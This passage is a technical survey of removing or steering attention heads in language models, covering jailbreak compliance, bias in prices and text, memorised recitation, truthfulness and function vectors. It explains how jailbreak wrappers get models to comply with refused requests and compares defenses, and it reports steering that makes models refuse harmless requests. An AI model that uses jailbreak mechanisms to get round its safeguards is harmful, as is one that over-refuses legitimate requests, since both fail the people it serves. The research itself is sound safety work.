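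One early attempt to control a model by removing heads dealt with conflicts between the prompt and what the model learned in training. If a prompt states that the capital of France is Rome, for example, the model can answer Rome or Paris. In 2024, Zhuoran Jin and colleagues found that some heads in later layers push the model towards the answer in the prompt, and others push it towards the answer it learned in training. Removing either group made models rely more on the other source.

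Removal suits this problem because the model already computes support for both answers. Suppose the stored-knowledge heads add 3 to the logit of "Paris", the prompt heads add 2 to the logit of "Rome", and all logits would otherwise be 0. The model answers "Paris", but removing the stored-knowledge heads makes it answer "Rome". Removing heads can't make it answer "Madrid", because no head affects that logit.

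### Harmful requests

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, often by wrapping the request in text such as role-play instructions. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) first suspected that jailbreaks work by drawing attention away from the request and towards the wrapper. They found that wrappers did this about as much when the model refused as when it complied, so attention patterns could not be used to choose which heads to remove.

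They therefore chose heads in two stages. They first screened heads using simple statistics of their outputs, the most useful being the change in the output's length. They then tested the effect of removing shortlisted heads from the model and selected those whose removal reduced compliance most. On new jailbreak prompts, the intact model complied 74% of the time. Removing the selected heads lowered this rate substantially, while responses to harmless instructions stayed close to normal.

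The test on harmless instructions matters because a model could stop complying with harmful requests by refusing everything. The test doesn't show whether the model lost other abilities, such as mathematics or factual recall, and Gautam and colleagues call the intervention a coarse edit.

Gentler interventions on selected heads changed compliance only weakly and inconsistently, even for heads that mattered when removed completely. These interventions multiplied the heads' outputs by 0.5, 1.5 or 2, or shifted their attention scores.

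### Is removal one end of a smooth scale?

Removing a head can be described as multiplying its output by 0. If the measured behaviour depended linearly on that output, multiplying by 0.5 would have half the effect of removal. The jailbreak results don't fit this pattern, but they could occur without a sudden change inside the model.

One possible reason is that compliance is a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose we multiply the head's output by α, and the logit for complying then exceeds the logit for refusing by 4α − 1.

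| α | Logit difference | Probability of complying | More likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 95% | Comply |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | Comply |
| 0 | −1 | 27% | Refuse |

Halving the head's output lowers the logit difference between complying and refusing by 2, and removing the head lowers it by another 2. If the model always gives its more likely response, it still complies after the halving but refuses after the removal.

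Later heads can produce a similar effect. Suppose a later head divides its attention between two positions, and the scaled head's output makes the match score of the first 8 higher than that of the second. The softmax then puts 99.97% of the attention on the first position. Halving the output reduces the gap to 4, and the first position still gets 98.2%. Removing the output closes the gap, and the first position's share drops to 50%.

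Both examples are compatible with the nearly straight lines Ahmad and colleagues found when they varied the dose, because those lines show a graded preference between two verdicts, not the share of responses that changed. Gautam's experiment can't show where the effect begins, because 0.5 was the only multiplier tested between removal and no change. Testing more multipliers below 0.5 and recording log-probabilities as well as responses would show whether the effect grows steadily or appears mostly near zero.

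For now, someone who wants a milder effect than full removal can't assume that a multiplier of 0.5 will produce it. If 0.5 fails, the heads may still be the right ones.

Gautam and colleagues used ablation to study the problem and proposed training to fix it. One of their methods trains a model to keep each head's attention on a wrapped request close to its attention on the plain request. This lowered the success rate of attacks on one benchmark from 49% to 24% in Gemma 3 27B, but raised it from 6% to 27% in a small Qwen model that originally refused almost everything.

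### Racial bias in prices

Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, asked Llama 3 8B how much to offer when buying a product from a named person. They varied only the name and compared the suggested prices for names that Americans associate with Black people and with white people:

bias = (mean price for Black-associated names − mean price for white-associated names) / standard deviation

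The average bias was −0.59 for the ten products chosen, which had the largest gaps out of 30. If suggested prices for a product had a standard deviation of $1,000, a bias of −0.59 would mean offering Black sellers $590 less.

They scored each head by the largest attention weight that any later token gave to the name. From the 40 highest-scoring heads for Black-associated names, they excluded any that were also among the top 5 for white-associated names, then zeroed the remaining 35 to 40 of the model's 1,024 heads. They also tried removing neurons (single coordinates inside the attention and feed-forward layers), which they scored by activation and weight.

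To test whether the choice generalises, they also selected components using other prompts and kept only those selected with every one of these prompts. The table gives the average bias on the ten products.

| Prompts used to choose the components | Bias without the heads | Bias without the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The same product | −0.17 | +0.07 |
| The nine other products | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| Nine prompts about services, activities and finance | −0.57 | −0.37 |

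Removing heads chosen for the same product eliminated about 71% of the bias, compared with about 3% for heads chosen from unrelated situations. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways specific to each situation, so whoever deploys a model for a particular purpose may be better placed than its developer to correct this bias.

The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison also varies the number of heads removed. Fewer heads qualify when each must be selected on every prompt, and the selection from unrelated situations altered the model least. Part of the weaker effect may therefore come from removing fewer heads. Removing the same number in each condition would separate the two explanations.

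The advantage of removing neurons over removing heads is also hard to interpret. The rule for neurons removes at least 5% of them, while the rule for heads removes under 4%. The neuron rule considers what a neuron contributes as well as whether it is active, whereas the head rule uses only attention.

Ma and colleagues removed a head by zeroing its values, which could also affect how many heads were removed. In Llama 3 8B, each group of four heads shares one set of values, so zeroing these values where the model first computes them would remove all four heads.

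At least 98% of the prices remained plausible after each kind of removal, so the model could still suggest prices. But a head that reads names may also be useful for many other tasks, such as keeping track of who did what in a story.

### Bias in generated text

Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Pruning*, looked for sets of heads whose removal lowers gender bias without making the model much worse at predicting text. They prompted models with sentences about different groups and used a classifier to score how toxic the continuations were. If T_g is the average toxicity for group g and T is the average over groups, then

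bias = Σ_g | T_g − T |

An earlier method tested the removal of each head separately. It protected the heads that mattered most for prediction and removed the others whose individual removal lowered bias most. As with duplicated heads, however, the effects of single removals don't necessarily add up. Testing combinations directly takes too long, since measuring one combination in Llama 2 7B took about 13 minutes. Dasu and colleagues therefore used a faster search:

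1. Remove random sets of heads, up to a fixed share of the total, and measure bias and perplexity each time.
2. Train two small networks to predict these measurements from the list of removed heads.
3. Search for a good set using the predictions, changing one head at a time. Accept every change that improves the weighted sum of bias and perplexity, and accept some that worsen it, so that the search doesn't get stuck. Accept fewer of these as the search goes on.
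4. Remove the best set from the real model and measure the result.

A prediction takes about a third of a millisecond, but the random removals in the first step take a lot of compute. Collecting about 27,000 measurements and training the networks took around 1,900 GPU hours. The table gives the results for four of the six models.

| Model | Most heads the search could remove | Gender bias | Perplexity |
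|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 20% | 0.402 → 0.255 | 43.6 → 52.1 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 5% | 0.435 → 0.285 | 17.4 → 18.5 |
| GPT-J 6B | 10% | 0.446 → 0.264 | 11.7 → 13.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5% | 0.400 → 0.316 | 6.8 → 7.2 |

The search could remove at most 44 of GPT-J's 448 heads, and removing the selected heads lowered bias by 41% but raised perplexity by 13%. The search did better than the earlier method on both measures in four of the six models. In Llama 2, though, the earlier method lowered bias to 0.342 with no increase in perplexity, which some users might prefer.

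A low bias score can also mean that the model no longer works. In GPT-Neo 125M, removing heads at random gave a bias score of 0.168, lower than any other method, but perplexity rose above 54 million. A model that writes only nonsense can score low on bias because its output is no different from one group to another. Dasu and colleagues point out this problem, so they include perplexity in the search.

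Removing heads chosen for gender bias also lowered bias concerning race, nationality, sexual orientation and age in all six models. Ma and colleagues found that removals generalise poorly, but the two groups measured different things. Dasu's measure depends on toxicity, so making all continuations less toxic can lower every bias at once. If three groups have toxicities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the bias is 0.2. Halving all three toxicities halves the bias, even though the relative differences stay the same. Comparing average toxicity before and after the removal would show how much of the improvement came from lower overall toxicity.

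### Recited training text

The experiments on bias removed heads that seemed to contribute to the unwanted behaviour. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* chose which heads to remove without using any memorised text. It removed as many as possible without harming prediction on a benchmark, then tested whether the model still reproduced its training text.

As in Voita and colleagues' method, training set a gate for each head, but here all the model's own weights stayed fixed. The training minimised

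max(0, loss with gates − original loss) + λ × (sum of the gates)

The first term penalises any increase in loss, and the second favours closing gates. The benchmark was either WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, or LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

A sequence counted as memorised if the model, given its opening tokens, exactly reproduced the same number of tokens that followed. The table shows the results for 32-token copies when the heads to remove were chosen using WikiText.

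| Model | Heads removed | Sequences recited | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 729 of 1,200 | 5,540 → 473 | 10.08 → 9.16 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 20,000 → 2,875 | 7.56 → 7.32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 20,000 → 3,500 | 6.90 → 6.73 |

When guided by LAMBADA, the method removed 244 to 558 heads, and recitation fell less than with the other benchmark. Across both benchmarks and three copy lengths (16, 32 and 50 tokens), recitation fell by 44% to 94%.

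The lower perplexity may reflect a better fit to WikiText rather than an overall improvement, because the heads to remove were chosen by training on other WikiText passages. For each pruned model, the paper reports perplexity only on the benchmark used to choose its heads. Testing the WikiText-pruned models on LAMBADA, and vice versa, would have been an easy way to check for losses on other text.

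Removing 729 random heads from GPT-2 XL left even fewer recited sequences, 330, but raised perplexity to 146.82. In this model, then, the careful choice of heads mainly protected the model's other predictions and wasn't what stopped the recitation. (The counts after random removal are the same for 729 heads as for 558, at all three copy lengths, so some of them are probably wrong.)

Exact copying is also easy to disrupt. The pruned GPT-2 XL copies 32 tokens in a row 8.5% of the time, and a model would have that rate if it had just a 7.4% chance of departing from the original at each token. Such a model could still produce many near-copies. The paper acknowledges that exact copying is a narrow measure of memorisation, and that longer prompts or random sampling might still recover training data.

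Some evidence does suggest that pruning has a selective effect, making the model much less certain about memorised continuations but only slightly less certain about other text. On memorised text, GPT-2 XL's top logit exceeded the second by 7.68 on average before pruning and by 3.86 afterwards. On other text, the gap fell only from 2.02 to 1.76.

### Better image search

Some researchers remove heads to improve a model's performance. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, uses a transformer to encode images. Researchers had earlier improved CLIP's performance on one image-classification task by manually selecting and removing heads in the last four layers that responded to misleading cues. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) automated the selection and extended it to all layers.

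The researchers first suppressed each of 144 heads in turn and measured how often the right image appeared among the top search results for a caption. On the validation images, suppressing a single head raised the score from 79.9 to at most 81.1. Suppressing all the heads that had seemed harmful individually raised it to 82.5. On separate test images, suppressing the same combination raised the score from 81.1 to 82.6. The smaller gain on the test images, 1.5 points rather than 2.6, suggests that part of the validation gain came from choosing heads to suit the validation images.

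They then searched for better combinations using 1,000 pairs of images and captions. In the smallest CLIP model they tested, the share of captions for which the model ranked the right image first rose from 38.8% to 41.3% on a standard set of photographs. But on a set of images that weren't natural photographs, the share fell from 17.1% to 14.6%. The heads that made photograph searches worse apparently helped with other images.

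Lin and colleagues call their intervention ablation, but it usually leaves part of the head's output in place. It multiplies the attention to image patches by 0.1 and then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. If a head originally gave patches a total weight s, it now gives them

0.1s / (1 − s + 0.1s)

This is 0.29 for s = 0.8 and 0.83 for s = 0.98, so a head that pays almost no attention to the class token still reads mostly from the image. The strength of the intervention therefore varies between heads and images. Its success shows that partial suppression can work, although it did not in the jailbreak experiment, which used different models, tasks and methods of suppression.

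### A different head missing from each attempt

Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, removed heads to get several different solutions to the same mathematics problem. They removed a different head each time and took the model's most likely answer, rather than choosing each token partly at random, which is the usual way to vary a model's answers.

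They first tested removing one head at a time in four layers of each of four models, on 500 problems. Most removals did little harm, and some raised accuracy in particular subjects. The largest gain they highlight came from removing head 0 of layer 15 in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which raised accuracy on counting and probability problems by 16%. Removing head 3 of the first layer lowered accuracy almost to zero.

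The gains are less impressive than they look because each is the best of dozens of removals. Suppose a subject has 70 problems and each removal changes whether the model is right on 10 of them, with improvements and losses equally likely. The net change then has a standard deviation of about three problems. The best of 50 removals would gain about seven problems, or 10 percentage points, by chance.

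Nguyen and colleagues trained a system to pick, for each question, the heads whose removal was most likely to give the right answer. For N attempts, it picks N heads and removes one per attempt. On new problems, the attempts included a correct answer more often than ordinary random sampling did for nearly all values of N, especially up to four. They also did better than removing heads picked at random from those that had worked well in training.

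Only someone who already knows the right answer can apply this measure. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of being correct, at least one of four attempts will be correct 76% of the time, but a user still has to identify the correct answer. But each head is removed for only one attempt, so damage to the model's other abilities doesn't last.

### When removal is a suitable tool

Removing a head eliminates its entire output on every text the model processes while the head is off. Removal is therefore best suited to suppressing a behaviour that a few heads promote, when those heads do little else. The five mathematics heads that Bair and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B meet these conditions well, since removing them hardly affected performance on general tasks.

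The same method failed on hazardous knowledge, a more realistic target. The one head whose removal lowered Llama 3.2 1B's biology score to chance probably handles the question format. A developer who checked only that score might therefore wrongly conclude that the model had lost its hazardous knowledge.

Recitation is an exception, because removing heads suppressed it even though many heads seem to contribute. One wrong token spoils an exact copy, so weakening the behaviour slightly at every step can mostly stop it. A one-word answer doesn't depend on a long run of correct tokens, and self-repair can preserve it, as it did when the name mover heads were removed from GPT-2 small. Removing those heads would therefore have been a poor way to stop the model from giving the right name.

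Removal also offers little control over what the model does instead. In Ma's experiment, removing heads left a bias of −0.17, and removing neurons reversed it slightly, to +0.07. The researchers could adjust the result only by trying different selections of heads or neurons and measuring the bias each time. To get a specific new behaviour, a developer usually has to add something the remaining heads don't supply, for instance a vector added to a head's output.

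## Why is steering at attention heads usually done by adding vectors?

*REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to steer at attention heads as three steps: choose a few heads, compute a vector for each, and add the vectors to the heads' outputs while the model generates text. The heads stay active. In 2023, one early method of this kind made models answer more truthfully, and another made them perform a task without instructions or examples.

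### Inference-Time Intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, started from the observation that a model's activations often distinguish true answers from false ones even when the model gives a false answer. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, with several true and false answers to each. Their method has five steps:

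1. Run the model on each question followed by one of its answers, and record every head's activation at the last token, just before the output projection.
2. For each head, train a probe, which is a simple linear classifier, to tell true answers from false ones using only that head's activation.
3. Keep the heads whose probes do best on answers left out of the training, 48 of them in the main experiment.
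4. For each of these heads, subtract the average activation on false answers from the average on true ones. This gives a direction θ. Also measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ.
5. Each time the model generates a token, add ασθ to the head's activation, where α sets the strength.

If r is the head's usual activation, its output becomes

(r + ασθ) W_O = r W_O + ασ θ W_O

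The first term is what the head would have written anyway, and the second is the same for every text. Li and colleagues point out that the second terms for the chosen heads in a layer therefore add up to one constant vector. A developer can store this vector in the layer's bias, a set of weights that the layer adds to its output whatever the input.

Each model's score was its share of true answers multiplied by its share of informative ones, because a model could be perfectly truthful by replying "I have no comment" to everything. Steering with heads and directions found using 5% of the questions raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 43.5%. In a separate test, steering raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. But putting solved examples in LLaMA's prompt worked better than steering it, with a score of 49.5%, and doing both gave 51.4%.

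The direction of the added vector mattered. In another test on LLaMA-7B, the model again scored 30.5% without steering. It scored 42.3% when steered along the truthful directions and only 31.2% with random directions, even with the strength tuned for each. The choice of heads mattered too, since steering all of them gave only 35.4%.

Steering also had drawbacks. LLaMA's loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.16 to 2.48 nats. In Vicuna, another instruction-trained model, the share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but judging from the scores, the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

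### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used heads as the source of a vector rather than as the place to add it. They scored heads with the method that Yin and Steinhardt later adopted, which measures how much a head's average output on clear examples of a task helps when the examples in the prompt are shuffled. They then built and used the vector as follows:

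1. Take the highest-scoring heads, which were 10 of the 448 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.
2. Average each head's output over many prompts with examples of one task, such as giving antonyms.
3. Add these averages together to get the function vector for that task.
4. Give the model a new word without any examples, and add the function vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers.

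Adding a vector made from the averaged outputs of chosen heads raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. A vector made by averaging the whole residual stream instead raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5%, so most of the benefit came from selecting the right heads.

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed "When I think of the word *x*, it usually means", adding the antonym vector raised the share of completions containing an antonym from 0.3% to 67.7%. The vector still produced antonyms 52.7% of the time when the sentence called for a synonym. In Quirke's test, by contrast, a task vector never overrode an explicit request for the opposite task, perhaps because Quirke used a model trained to follow instructions.

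Later papers have varied the prompts and the vectors. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the method from example-based prompts to other kinds of task prompt. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) replaces each head's raw average with its deviation from a mean-field prediction, so that the vector contains only what is specific to the task.

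### Which heads to steer

Both methods choose heads without removing any. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removal would be a better way to choose them. The study used three models with 10.7 to 14 billion parameters and three tasks: making the model refuse harmless requests, criticise a poem the user says they love, or answer in verse.

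For each task, they wrote 50 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Respond in prose" and "Respond in verse", and collected the model's response to each. To score a head by patching, they ran the model on the prose prompt but gave the head the output it has on the verse prompt. The score is

log p(verse response) − log p(prose response)

where both probabilities come from the patched model. To score a head by knockout, they used the same formula but set the head's output to zero. They also tried a faster gradient estimate of patching, the probes from Inference-Time Intervention, and a random choice.

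Knockout here only ranks the heads. In every case, the researchers then switched all the heads back on and steered the chosen ones in one of three ways. With m₊ for a head's average output on the verse prompts and m₋ for its average on the prose prompts, these are:

- Difference in means: add α(m₊ − m₋) to the head's output.
- Mean steering: replace the head's output with αm₊.
- ReFT: train a small change to the head's output on pairs of prompts and desired responses.

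A response counted as a success only if another language model gave it top marks for the intended property, relevance and fluency. With difference-in-means steering, Qwen-14B refused 46% of harmless requests with heads chosen by patching, 27% with heads chosen by knockout and 25% with random heads. These figures are averages over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads, and the best combinations did much better.

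The next table averages the published rates over all nine combinations of model and task.

| Heads chosen by | Difference in means | Mean steering | ReFT | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Gradient estimate of patching | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Probes | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Random choice | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Knockout | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

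When the steering added a difference in means, knockout did better than random choice in all nine combinations and better than probes in six. For verse in Qwen-14B, it was the best method, at 0.36 against 0.28 for patching. Probes were best for refusal in OLMo-13B, at 0.58 against 0.55. Knockout is therefore a useful guide to where to add a vector, but usually not as good as patching. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues conclude that knockout is worse than both probes and random choice, which is true of the average in the last column, though the gap between knockout and random choice is tiny.

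One likely reason is that knockout tests the wrong prompt. Suppose a head adds 4 to the model's preference for verse when the prompt asks for verse, and nothing when it asks for prose. Zeroing this head on the prose prompt changes nothing, so its knockout score is zero. Patching in the head's output from the verse prompt raises the preference by 4, which suggests that the head is a good place to steer.

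A head can be a good place to steer even if its output never varies. *Causal Abstraction* notes that steering may target activations that have the same value on every input. Replacing such an activation with its value on another text has no effect, but adding a vector to it may still change the model's output.

Among methods that don't remove heads, there is still no settled way to choose which ones to steer. REAL, a method from Zhan and colleagues, trains a small network on each head's activations, which can pick up patterns that a linear probe misses. In Qwen2.5-7B, the 48 heads it ranked highest for truthfulness had little overlap with the 48 ranked highest by linear probe. Across eight models, REAL improved truthfulness scores by an average of 20% relative to Inference-Time Intervention, so a score of 40 would become 48. But REAL also steers the most relevant heads more strongly, so the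 choice of heads may not account for the whole gain.

### Can removal do what an added vector does?

Adding a function vector can supply a property that the rest of the model doesn't already provide, which removing a head can't do. GPT-J rarely gave the right answers without the vector. However, Todd and colleagues tested only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten examples, so the vector triggered an ability that the model already had. The vector also had much less effect when added in late layers, which suggests that the layers after it carry out the task. Adding a vector can thus supply what a particular run lacks, but these results don't show that it can supply knowledge or skill that the model never learned.

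Removal also gives the developer no choice of direction, because it always subtracts whatever the head writes on the current text. With a vector, the developer can choose the direction, reverse it, adjust its strength or combine it with others. Todd and colleagues combined function vectors for tasks on lists of countries:

last capital = last item + first capital − first item

Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model performing the combined task should answer "Paris", the capital of the last country. GPT-J's accuracy was 60% with the combined vector, compared with 15% with a function vector taken directly from examples of that task and 32% with ten examples in the prompt. But when the task was to translate the last item into French, accuracy was 6% with the combined vector and 45% with the examples in the prompt.

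A third argument is that removing a head discards everything it does, while adding a vector leaves its usual output in place. The results of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues partly test this, because mean steering also discards the head's usual output, by overwriting it. With heads chosen by patching, adding a difference in means had a higher average success rate than overwriting in eight of the nine combinations. Overwriting did worst with heads chosen by knockout, as one would expect if the model's ordinary responses depend most on those heads.

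The test is only partial because the two methods use different vectors, and a strength of 10 isn't equivalent between them. At its best setting, overwriting sometimes worked as well as adding. Its success rate for refusal in Qwen-14B was 1.00, compared with 0.94 for adding. But for verse in OLMo-13B, it reached only 0.28, compared with 0.94 for adding. Leaving the head's output in place seems to make steering more reliable, but it isn't always necessary.

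The model may also compensate for a removed head. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) gives an extreme example from Gemma-4-26B, a multimodal model. With three heads set to zero, its accuracy on questions about matching relations fell to chance when it answered directly, but returned to 100% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Removing these heads therefore wouldn't suppress the ability if a user asked for step-by-step reasoning.

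But compensation is a weak argument for adding vectors, because it can also counteract them. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found oppose a signal in proportion to its strength, so they should oppose an added signal as well as weaken when a signal disappears. A developer can overcome some of this opposition by making the added vector stronger, whereas a head that has been removed can't contribute any less, although its output can still be reversed.

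### Suppressing part of a head's output

Suppression may work well for truthfulness. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ordinary steering vector but uses it to edit weights. For each head, the method measures the cosine between the vector and the head's average output. It strengthens heads with a positive cosine, which usually write in the desired direction, and suppresses heads with a negative cosine, which usually write against it. Heads with a cosine close to zero are left unchanged.

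The edit changes the head's output projection, but their formulas reduce to a simple change in its output. If o is the head's output and u is the steering direction, scaled to length 1, then the new output is

o + c (o · u) u

where c is a number that stays fixed for each head. This multiplies the part of the output along u by 1 + c and leaves the rest unchanged.

| c | Effect on the head's output along u |
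|---|---|
| 1 | Doubles it |
| 0 | Leaves it unchanged |
| −½ | Halves it |
| −1 | Removes it |

Suppose a head writes (−2, 3) and u, the desired direction, is (1, 0). With c = −1, the edit changes the output to (0, 3), which removes the component opposing u and keeps the 3. Removing the head would discard both components. Adding the vector (2, 0) would also give (0, 3) on this text. But on a text where the head writes (0, 3), adding the vector would give (2, 3), while the edit would change nothing.

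In Gemma-2-2B, the best edits for truthfulness were mostly negative, and editing the feed-forward layers had so little effect that Sun and colleagues left them unedited. They suggest the gain came mainly from suppressing heads that promote false answers. Across the two models they tested for truthfulness, their method scored 9.8% higher than the best vector-adding method when both did equally well on unrelated tasks.

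This is evidence against a general rule that steering should add vectors, but it doesn't show that suppression is better than addition. In that comparison, the vectors were added to whole layers rather than selected heads. Sun and colleagues say that suppressing heads is more effective than changing feed-forward layers, but that compares places to edit rather than ways of steering the same heads. They also write that several models had mostly negative edits, but they name only Gemma.

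They ran a comparison with Inference-Time Intervention on a different task, making Llama 2 7B refuse harmful requests phrased as jailbreaks. The table shows the average refusal rate for two kinds of jailbreak and the average accuracy on three unrelated benchmarks.

| Model | Refusal of jailbreaks | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| Vectors added at 96 heads | 70.5% | 27.2% |
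| Vectors added at 192 heads | 81.8% | 9.0% |
| Edited weights | 88.2% | 28.0% |

The edits did better on both measures, but the methods chose different components, and the edits also changed feed-forward layers. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the intervention's form. Isolating it would require comparing constant addition along a direction with suppression along the same direction, in the same heads.

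### How reliable are added vectors?

A vector that works on one set of prompts may fail on another. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested three models, and the best setting made each one criticise a poem in all 50 test cases. But they had used the same 50 prompts to choose the heads and compute the vectors. On new prompts, where an expert stated an opinion about language research, success fell to between 10% and 30%. The refusal vectors transferred better, with 40% to 80% success, and the verse vectors ranged from 20% to 80%.

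Results also vary between models. The best difference-in-means setting that used fewer than 10% of the heads made Qwen-14B and OLMo-13B refuse harmless requests about 95% of the time, but SOLAR-10.7B only 64% of the time. Radwan's sentiment direction steered Llama and Mistral models but not Qwen or Gemma.

A stronger steering vector doesn't always produce more of the desired behaviour. Sun and colleagues added steering vectors to Llama 2 70B at four strengths to make it refuse jailbreaks.

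| Strength | Refusal of jailbreaks | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.6% | 51.8% |
| 0.5 | 74.3% | 50.4% |
| 1.0 | 78.9% | 48.1% |
| 1.5 | 79.4% | 37.9% |
| 2.0 | 57.7% | 23.0% |

At a strength of 2, the model refused fewer jailbreaks than it did without steering and lost more than half its accuracy on other tasks. The edited weights raised the refusal rate to 97.0%, but they also reduced accuracy to 35.7%.

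Strong steering may do this damage because it produces activations that no real text would. *Causal Abstraction* notes this risk, which resembles the spoofing that zero ablation can cause. Inference-Time Intervention worked best on LLaMA-7B at strengths of 15 to 20. Suppose a head's activations along the truthful direction average 0.5 on true answers and −0.5 on false ones, with a standard deviation of 1. A strength of 15 moves both averages to around 15, far outside the range that later layers received in training.

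More refusals can also mean the model is refusing indiscriminately. With the strongest vector that Sun and colleagues tested, Llama 2 7B refused 80.1% of jailbreaks, up from 49.9%, but it also refused 76.0% of harmless requests that sound risky, up from 60.1%. With the edited weights, it refused 88.1% of jailbreaks and 66.4% of the harmless requests.

Adding a vector to a head's output also does not change which tokens that head attends to. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) therefore combines added vectors with direct changes to the attention scores of selected heads. Changing the scores matters when the prompt contains the right information but the model attends to the wrong part of the prompt.

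Choosing heads may be unnecessary for some simple behaviours. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that steering every head worked as well as steering chosen heads for some models and tasks, and that steering a random 3% of heads was enough to make a model criticise the poems. They expect the choice to matter more when a developer wants to control several properties at once, but haven't tested this.
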